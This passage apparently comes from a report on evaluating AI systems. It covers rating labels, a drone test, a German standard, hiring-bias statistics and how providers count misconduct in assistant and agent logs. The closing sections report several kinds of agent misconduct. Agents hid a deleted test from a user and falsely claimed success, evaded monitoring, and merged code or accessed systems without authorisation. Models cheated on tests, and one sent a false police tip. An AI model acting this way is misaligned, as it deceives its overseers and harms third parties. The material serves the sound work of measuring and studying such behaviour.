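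Under the VDE rules, a D on a negative anchor is just a score of 3. Martin and colleagues treat it as a failure in this setting, so the whole criterion gets a D. If the failure stops there and averaging resumes, the principle of resilience gets a C, while the broader principle of preventing harm and the value of well-being each get a B. If the failure carries upwards, all three get a D.

The example shows that adding principles to the model can have the side effect of hiding bad grades. A grade in VPCIO can go through four rounds of averaging between indicator and value, compared with two in the VDE catalogue, and each extra round can make a bad grade less visible in the result.

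### REBAR's two numbers

A test for autonomous drones avoids some of these problems by reporting two numbers. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, adapts the four layers of VCIO to simulated missions. It starts with five principles for the military use of AI, including reliability and governability, and breaks them down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables.

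Unlike most observables in the VDE catalogue, those in REBAR measure what a system does. One is whether the drone recognises a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it appears. A language model turns a written description of a mission into settings for the simulator, and the software then varies conditions such as the weather or the number of bystanders, which can produce thousands of versions of one mission.

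Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the simulated conditions and not on how well the drone flies. For recognising vehicles, the sample table rates the rain, the fog, the drone's altitude and how far the time is from solar noon. The lowest of these four ratings becomes the difficulty, because success in easy conditions proves only that the drone can cope with easy conditions. But the rule can underrate a hard test. A flight without rain would have a difficulty of only 10, the lowest rating in the table, even in the thickest fog the table lists.

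If the drone passes an observable, it scores the difficulty, adjusted by a few points for how clearly it passed. If it fails, it gets no score. A key attribute then takes the lowest score among the observables the drone passed. A separate confidence value gives the share it passed. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with two runs, leaving out the small adjustments:

| | Difficulty | Run 1 | Run 2 |
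|---|---|---|---|
| First observable | 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Second observable | 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Third observable | 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Score for the key attribute | | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | | 100% | 66% |

In the second run, the drone failed the easiest of the three observables and its score rose from 30 to 50. A buyer who required a score of at least 45 would reject the first run, in which the drone passed everything, and accept the second. The two runs together get a score of 40 with a confidence of 83 per cent.

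Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately. It works if people read both numbers, but a higher score on its own does not mean a drone did better. A buyer could first require a minimum confidence and compare scores only among the drones that reach it. Counting a failure as zero would also remove the anomaly, but a single failure would then reduce the run's score to zero.

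The confidence value also depends on what the evaluator counts. The example counts observables, and the drone passed two of the three. The general formula counts the items one level down, which here are two behaviours. Both behaviours still have a score in the second run, so the formula would give a confidence of 100 per cent despite the failure. Evaluators who adopt the method should therefore count observables, as the example does.

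The team tried REBAR on a drone that searched an area for military targets, such as a mobile radar system, and reported them. They ran 215 simulated configurations and gave results for five of the 43 key attributes. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But confidence that it would refrain from marking targets near civilian bystanders was low, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present. Averaging the five attributes could have produced a respectable score despite this weakness, because the drone did well on the other four.

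According to the team, this kind of evidence takes a great deal of labour to produce, because people who understand both robotics and the field of use must break down the principles and keep the breakdown up to date. A simulation also cannot show whether a physical kill switch will work.

### How much a use requires

A system's rating on the 2020 label does not depend on its use. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives the example of a tool that estimates whether convicted criminals will reoffend. The tool would have the same grades whether a court used it in parole hearings or officials used it to choose reintegration measures after release. A mistake in a parole hearing could keep someone in prison, so that use should require better grades.

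The group set the required level using a risk matrix that Krafft and Zweig proposed in 2019. One axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers damage to fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. The group warns against simply multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, because that could equate an unlikely but catastrophic nuclear accident with going out without an umbrella before a storm.

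The other axis is how much the people affected depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human decides whether to act on the system's output, if they can switch to another system or avoid it, and if they can challenge a decision and get it corrected in time. The same recommendation algorithm can therefore need hardly any regulation when it picks clothing advertisements but a lot when it controls access to medicines.

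The matrix has five classes:

| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating; the group expected most AI systems to be in this class |
| 1 | An interface for analysing the system from outside, and an explanation of its part in the decision process |
| 2 | Disclosure of input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and quality figures that others can verify |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with information that experts can check in a reasonable time |
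| 4 | No AI |

Regulators would decide which uses belong in which class and what grades each class requires. For example, the group suggests that a system in class 2 might need at least a B for every value, so a strong grade for privacy could not make up for a weak one for transparency. In class 4, no grade would be good enough. The group's example is autonomous weapons, so a drone that attacked targets on its own would be ruled out however well it scored on a test like REBAR.

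The CV tool is harder to classify. Recruiters can overrule it, which makes applicants less dependent on its scores. But applicants cannot choose a different tool, and they are unlikely to challenge its decisions if they do not know it was used. The group assigns class 3 to systems used without the knowledge of the people affected. Telling applicants about the tool and giving them a way to contest its decisions might therefore move it to class 2 without any change to the software.

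A required grade means little without a rule for combining the indicator grades. If the overall rating is the lowest indicator grade, "at least a B" means no indicator may have a C or worse. Under the VDE rules, the employer that never reads rejected files could still get an A for accountability and easily meet the requirement.

Martin and colleagues go further and argue that the aggregation rule should depend on what the system is used for. They compare two invented failures. In the first, a robot sent into a radiological danger zone detects 95 per cent of people in general but only 50 per cent of people of colour. If each group had 100 people in the zone, the robot would miss 50 people of colour and five others. In the second, a face-swapping photo app gives worse results when one face belongs to a white person and the other to a person of colour.

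In both cases, the system fails a negative anchor on fairness during development. Martin and colleagues argue that the robot's failure should carry up to the value of justice, because lives may depend on detection. They consider it reasonable to average the failure with other grades for the app, which people use for private entertainment, as long as the low grade for non-discrimination is made public. Carrying the app's failure up could lead to advice against buying it or even to a ban. They add that the app could do serious harm if someone used it to spread manipulated photos without consent, so its classification also depends on how people use it.

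People affected by the same use can also have conflicting needs. The robot's operator has to understand its detections in detail, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. Martin and colleagues suggest either taking the lowest grade or writing separate questions for each group.

Their robot example has a weakness, however, because they take the indicators for fairness during development from the VDE catalogue, where the size of a gap does not affect the grade, as with the CV tool's selection rates. Carrying failures upwards helps only if an indicator registers them.

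### The MISSION KI standard

A German standard combines the rating and the required level in one procedure. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced it on 26 November 2025 as a product of MISSION KI, the national initiative that had drawn on the Joint Specification. VDE developed the standard with the consultancy PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two testing organisations, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. It is voluntary and covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, which normally excludes tools that screen job applicants. An employer might still use it for a chatbot that answers questions about its products.

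According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's catalogue of AI tools, the standard is aimed particularly at start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. A company can assess its own system in four steps:

1. It describes the system's purpose, main components, interfaces and setting.
2. It analyses the protection needs, which means deciding how critical each requirement is for this use. The usual levels are high, moderate and low.
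3. It grades the system with a VCIO catalogue on a scale from A to D, where a D means that the system does not meet the requirement. It supports the grades with documents and technical tests.
4. It compares the ratings with the protection needs and writes a report. It can also ask an outside body to validate the result.

The second step can remove any value from the assessment except reliability, which a company must always assess. In the OECD's example of a system that optimises power distribution, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions depend on technical data, but transparency matters a great deal because operators and authorities must be able to check why power went where it did.

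To pass, the system must reach the level that each protection need implies, and a high need requires an A. Strong results elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall, so at this stage the standard resembles the minimum requirements of 2020. However, the OECD describes the rule both as a test of each criterion and as a test of each value. The difference could matter, because a value can receive a good rating even when one of its criteria is weak.

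The OECD's description also doesn't specify how the indicators' grades combine into a rating for a criterion. Suppose the grades are A, A, A, B and D. If the rating is the lowest grade, the criterion gets a D. If the rating is the average, with A counted as 0 and D as 3, the result is 0.8, which rounds to a B. The system would fail a high protection need under both rules. But if a moderate need required a B, the system would pass only if the grades were averaged.

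A pass, which the OECD calls a plausibility check, means only that the documented measures appear appropriate for the needs identified. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, although some ratings depend on whether the company has explicitly accepted it.

The company also has considerable influence over how demanding the test is. It judges the protection needs and then grades itself against them, although the standard defines when it may leave out a value. The 2020 group would have let regulators choose the risk class. It also initially suggested that manufacturers could declare grades E to G on the seven-letter scale themselves, but would need an independent assessment for grades A to D. Self-assessment is easier to defend for systems below the high-risk threshold, since the 2020 group expected most AI systems to need no rating. A buyer should still check who set the protection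 needs before relying on a pass.

There is little evidence of how the standard works in practice. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers companies consulting and workshops on the assessment but names no system that has been through it. The OECD's entry lists no use cases. Without results from real assessments, it is hard to tell whether the standard separates good systems from bad ones or whether nearly every company that completes the assessment passes.

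Under the standard, a test result applies only to the version the company assessed. It becomes invalid if the intended purpose changes, if someone significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions shift materially, for example through drift. The employer would know if it gave its chatbot a new task, and the vendor would know if it replaced the underlying model. But drift can happen without anyone deciding to change anything, so a pass could become invalid without either of them noticing. The standard therefore includes guidance on monitoring whether a result is still valid.

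## Output evidence from systems that make decisions about people

A system that scores or selects people usually keeps a decision log, which is the first place to look for drift or unequal treatment. The CV tool's log has a row for each applicant, with the score, the tool's decision and any change a recruiter made. If the employer also records applicants' sex and, later, how well its hires do the job, an evaluator can compare the tool's treatment of men and women in several ways. Some of these comparisons conflict, so the tool may be unable to look fair on all of them.

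### The impact ratio

The simplest comparison needs only the decisions and each applicant's group:

- Selection rate = applicants in the group who passed ÷ all applicants in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose in a later month 1,000 men and 400 women apply, and the tool passes 300 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rates are again 30 and 21 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

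The best-known threshold is four-fifths, or 0.80. Under guidelines dating from 1978, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a ratio below this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend its selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse impact law may apply to AI hiring tools.

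The CV tool falls below the line, but 84 women are not many to base a ratio on. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty works with the logarithm of the ratio:

- Standard error = √[(1 − 0.30) ÷ 300 + (1 − 0.21) ÷ 84] ≈ 0.108
- 95% interval = 0.70 × e^(±1.96 × 0.108) ≈ 0.57 to 0.87

The interval excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. But it includes 0.80, so the true ratio could still be above that threshold. Three months of data with the same monthly volume and rates would narrow the interval to about 0.62 to 0.79. The EEOC allows evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

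When many people apply, even a ratio above the line can reflect a real difference. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and the tool passed 30 and 27 per cent, the ratio would be 0.90, but chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. Under the guidelines, smaller differences may therefore count if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. The ratio also depends on how many people a tool passes. A tool that passed 95 per cent of men and 86 per cent of women would have the same nine-point gap as the CV tool and a ratio of 0.91, but would reject women nearly three times as often as men.

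An evaluator also has to choose which decision to count. US agencies usually look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they normally don't examine its parts. Suppose the employer hires 30 of the 1,000 men and 12 of the 400 women, or 3 per cent of each. The overall ratio is 1.0 because interviewers favoured the women who reached them. That result may satisfy an agency, but it is weak evidence in the tool's favour, since the tool still rejected women at a higher rate.

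The four-fifths threshold may soon lose its official standing. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines. The ratio could also still be calculated, and 0.80 was only ever a rule of thumb, since applicants would not notice a difference between 0.79 and 0.81.

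### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates do not show whether the tool's decisions were right. For that, an evaluator needs to know which applicants were suitable, here meaning that they would have done the job well. The evaluator can then calculate four more measures for each group:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Unsuitable applicants who passed ÷ all unsuitable applicants |
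| False negative rate | Suitable applicants the tool rejected ÷ all suitable applicants |
| Positive predictive value | Suitable applicants who passed ÷ all applicants who passed |
| Calibration | At each score, suitable applicants ÷ all applicants with that score |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines three fairness criteria for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, at each score value, the share of people who have the predicted outcome is equal across groups. It satisfies predictive parity if the positive predictive value, which is the share of people above the cut-off who have the outcome, is equal across groups. It satisfies error rate balance if the false positive and false negative rates are each equal across groups. A calibrated score can still lack predictive parity, because the people above the cut-off in one group may have higher scores on average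 than those in the other.

Which error matters most depends on the use. A CV tool's false negatives deny suitable applicants a chance at the job. In a parole hearing, a false positive can keep someone in prison. Some risk tools are used to direct help to people, as Chouldechova notes, and their false negatives are people who miss out on that help.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose an evaluator somehow learned how suitable all 1,400 applicants were, and found this:

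| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants | 375 (37.5%) | 105 (26.25%) |
| Applicants who passed | 300 | 84 |
| Suitable applicants who passed | 225 | 63 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |

Among both men and women, three in four people who pass are suitable. The tool also rejects the same share of suitable men and suitable women. But an unsuitable man is more likely to pass than an unsuitable woman, and the impact ratio is still 0.70.

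The vendor could equalise the false positive rates by passing 14 more unsuitable women. This would raise the impact ratio to 0.82, just over the four-fifths threshold. But only 64 per cent of the women who passed would then be suitable, and recruiters who noticed might start to trust a woman's pass less than a man's.

The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. Chouldechova shows how the measures are tied together, writing p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates:

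FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, but the prevalence of the predicted outcome differs between them, its false positive rate must also differ, unless it makes no false positive errors.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without assuming a cut-off. They set three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and can approximately meet them only if one of those is nearly true. The proof covers human decisions as well as algorithms, so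 an employer that replaced the tool with recruiters' estimates of each applicant's chances would face the same conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both results came out of the argument over COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica and its developer judged so differently. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated medium and high scores alike as predictions of it. Their figures for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants were:

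| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, emphasised the last row, where the difference is small. Chouldechova's equation shows that, with these base rates, COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Even if it had had a positive predictive value of 61 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent for everyone, its false positive rates would have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for White defendants.

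*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its data set inflated the overall reoffending rate, which falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent when corrected. The correction also changes the predictive values but makes little difference to the error rates at the centre of the complaint.

The two sides were in effect answering different people's questions. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to label him dangerous anyway, while a judge wants to know how far she can rely on the label and whether it means the same for every defendant. Both are reasonable questions about fairness. Choosing an indicator is an ethical decision because it means deciding which question should count for more when the answers conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues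 decline to recommend any of their three conditions over the others.

Evaluators also have to decide which groups to compare. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with high scores reoffended, but only 47.5 per cent of women did. The score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, even though Black and White defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates. An evaluator who compared only races would have missed the difference between men and women.

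Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that because some criteria exclude each other, people with different standpoints, not only machine-learning specialists, should negotiate them. The VDE catalogue lets an organisation define fairness for itself, so the vendor in the CV example could truthfully report equal predictive values and equal false negative rates without mentioning the impact ratio of 0.70.

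The measures are still not arbitrary. One tool can be worse than another on every measure, and a more accurate tool can reduce errors for both groups even if it cannot make all the rates equal.

### What the log leaves out

An employer can observe the performance only of people it hires, whereas the CV example assumed that someone knew how suitable every applicant was. The people hired are a small and carefully chosen part of the 384 who passed, and the employer will never see most of the 1,016 rejected applicants at work. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate either error rate from the log, since both require knowing which rejected applicants were suitable.

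An employer can partly fill this gap by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected. With the invented figures above, 100 rejected men would include about 21 suitable ones, and 100 rejected women about 13. That would be enough to estimate the false negative rates roughly, although an interview also only predicts how someone will do the job.

Recorded outcomes can also mislead. ProPublica counted arrests because nobody has a list of all offences. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's measured base rate will be too high, and some of the tool's predictions that look correct will be wrong. A CV tool has the same problem if job performance is recorded only in ratings by managers who prefer men.

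Even a small amount of missing data on applicants' sex can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose 100 more people applied in the same month without stating their sex, and the tool passed 30 of them. The ratio would be 0.95 if those 30 were all women and the 70 rejected were all men, and 0.56 if it was the other way round. Neither extreme is likely, but this range results from missing data on fewer than 7 per cent of applicants. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and agencies may infer adverse impact from missing data if the employer has too few people from a group in the job. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the commission has separately proposed dropping the record-keeping requirements.

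The ratio leaves out people who never applied. If a job advertisement puts off most women, the few who apply may be very confident and well qualified, and the tool may pass them at the same rate as men. The ratio would then be 1.0, although women had far less chance of getting the job. Conversely, a campaign that encourages women with less experience to apply can lower the ratio even as more women pass. The guidelines provide for both situations, but only someone who knows how the employer recruits can recognise them.

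### Paired testing

A decision log covers different people, so a gap in outcomes between men and women may be due to sex, experience or something nobody recorded. Paired testing avoids this problem by submitting two cases that differ in only one respect. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour-market studies in which researchers answered real job advertisements with fictitious applications and compared callback rates. Outsiders can use paired testing without seeing a decision log. Companies seldom publish these logs in full, even where the law requires a bias audit of hiring tools, as in New York City.

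In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and output "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate a phone screen.

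Only pairs that receive different answers can reveal bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points an earlier study found among large US employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, even after correction for testing many models at once, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on either race or gender. The older generation consists of a single model, so these results are weak evidence for the reversal between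 generations that Gao and colleagues describe. It is safer to conclude that the direction of bias varies by model, so an employer cannot infer it from the history of human discrimination or from a test of the model it used last year.

The result also depends on what the tester asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in versions for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short assessment, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The suggested jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men, so a tester who checked only those suggestions would have found little difference between genders.

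These pairs differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The male versions contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 300 résumés with identical wording. A male name, title and pronouns on their own raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where the effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The rest came from the adjectives and phrases, which real applicants can choose, though men and women may have learned to choose different ones.

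Other paired tests have found no statistically significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage and fixed its analysis in advance. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and asking a model to rate candidates instead of ranking them affected results about as much as changing their demographics. But according to Keita and colleagues, a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, with gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. An evaluator should therefore test the CV tool with the employer's own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off.

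Paired tests can also miss disparities. If the CV tool marks down career breaks, and more women than men have them, swapping "Emily" for "Ryan" on the same CV won't change the result, because both versions have the same break. The tool would pass the test even with an impact ratio of 0.70. An internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and a test that changed only first names could have missed that too. The log is better for detecting a gap, and paired testing is better for isolating its cause, provided the tester varies the right feature.

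Testing a live system also takes many applications. If an employer's tool treated the two applicants in a pair differently as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did, and had the same 2.12-point bias, an outsider would need roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Nearly all employers would notice 2,000 fictitious applicants, but the vendor could run the same test on a copy of the tool without involving any employer.

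## Output evidence from assistants and agents

A CV-screening tool either passes or rejects an applicant, so its decisions are easy to count. An assistant such as ChatGPT can write almost anything, and an agent, which takes actions such as editing files or filling in web forms, can do hundreds of different things in one task. A full log records every word and action, but not whether an answer was honest or an action went beyond what the user allowed. An evaluator has to define what counts as a dishonest answer or an unauthorized action, choose which records to examine, and find a way to review them.

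### Turning conversations into counts

Evaluators can have people read a random sample of conversations, which works for common behaviour but can miss rare behaviour. If something happens once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no cases. Reading only the conversations that users complained about would find more cases, but it would not show how common they are. Providers therefore have language models read very large samples and label each conversation according to a written definition.

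The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI models break their rules. One set of figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 4,508 people and 5.7 million attempts. In that set, 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but 26 per cent of the people succeeded at least once. The same problem arises in counting agents' actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one Claude model attacked a real company's website in four test runs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts this as one incident.

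### Two provider studies

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied which values Claude expresses in real use. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed those unlikely to involve value judgements, which left about 308,000. A language model then identified the values Claude expressed in each conversation and sorted them into a hierarchy. There were 3,307 distinct values, most of them related to usefulness, such as professionalism and clarity. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2 per cent of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent.

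It is hard to judge Claude's ethics from these figures. Strong support could mean that Claude respected people's choices or that it flattered them. Claude could also express transparency in an answer that left out something important. The team acknowledged that using Claude to label its own conversations might bias the results towards the values Anthropic had trained it to have. The study was more useful for finding anomalies. In a few small clusters of conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality, which Anthropic had tried to train out, and the team suspected that these users had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

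OpenAI measured something closer to harm. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated how many users showed possible signs of distress:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

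The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent was roughly 560,000 people.

The table shows how often users have such conversations with ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse. OpenAI also estimated that a recent update had cut unsatisfactory answers in these areas by 65 to 80 per cent, but working out how many people still get a bad answer also requires the rate of such answers. Experts also disagree about what a bad answer is. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers, they agreed with each other in 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

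### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. A classifier looking for something rare has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to find a real case. Two figures describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unflagged.

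Suppose a provider wants to know how often its assistant encourages a user's delusions. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent flags 0.30 per cent of conversations. Its false positive rate is 100 − 99.8 = 0.2 per cent, and the true share follows from this formula:

- True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)
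- True share = (0.30% − 0.20%) ÷ (80% − 0.20%) ≈ 0.13%

In a million conversations, the numbers would be about:

| | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,002 | 1,998 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 251 | 996,749 | 997,000 |
| Total | 1,253 | 998,747 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.8 per cent of all conversations correctly, but two thirds of its flags are false. The share of conversations that should be flagged is less than half the share it flags.

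The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the specificity were 99.9 per cent, the true share would be 0.25 per cent. If it were 99.7 per cent, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and there might be no real cases.

False alarms also hide trends. If the provider halved the number of real cases, the flagged share would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25 per cent, a drop of one sixth.

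The provider can avoid having to measure specificity this precisely by having people read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations. If about 333 are real cases, then real flagged cases make up a third of 0.30 per cent, or 0.10 per cent of all conversations. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80 per cent to allow for missed cases gives 0.13 per cent again.

Sensitivity is harder to check. In this example, only about one in 4,000 unflagged conversations is a real case, so reviewers would have to read tens of thousands to find a handful of real cases. The provider could instead test the classifier on known cases, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones it has missed. Without an estimate of sensitivity and a check of the flagged conversations, a published share of 0.30 per cent shows little more than how often the classifier flagged a conversation.

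### Reading an agent's log

For an agent, an evaluator can compare the actions in the log with the user's instructions and with the agent's account of its work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this for 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert and mentioned this in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the tests and left out the deletion.

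Zhang looked for two kinds of misconduct, misrepresenting success and evading monitoring, and found severe cases of each in around 2 per cent of sessions, which would be roughly 170 sessions for each. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. The sessions came from a public data set and from traffic at Zhang's own research group, Transluce, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

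An agent's log is much better evidence of what it did than its answers when asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Logs reveal incidents only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access.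 The company noticed them in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

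The search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would catch all four about 6 per cent of the time, and one that caught 80 per cent would do so about 41 per cent of the time. A few incidents could therefore remain undetected, even after a search of 481 million transcripts.

### The false police tip

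A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

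In one incident, Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the public tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

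Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

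Both organisations had a record of the event all along, but the police had no reason to suspect that an AI had written the text, and Anthropic had to find the transcript among a vast number of others. An evaluator could use the time between an event and its discovery as an indicator, since even a strict duty to report incidents has no effect until someone notices one.

The case also shows that what a classifier flags depends on how an event is defined. Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in or register anywhere, give out personal details, buy anything or send destructive content. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A classifier that checked only for broken instructions could therefore have passed the transcript as harmless, while one that checked for false statements to third parties should have flagged it.

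Anthropic's report consists of examples, so it shows that such actions happen but not how often. To calculate a rate, an evaluator would also need the number of tasks in which Claude could have done something similar, and an estimate of how many cases the review missed.

### Rates from tests

Tests produce rates of misconduct. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not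 report the deletion.

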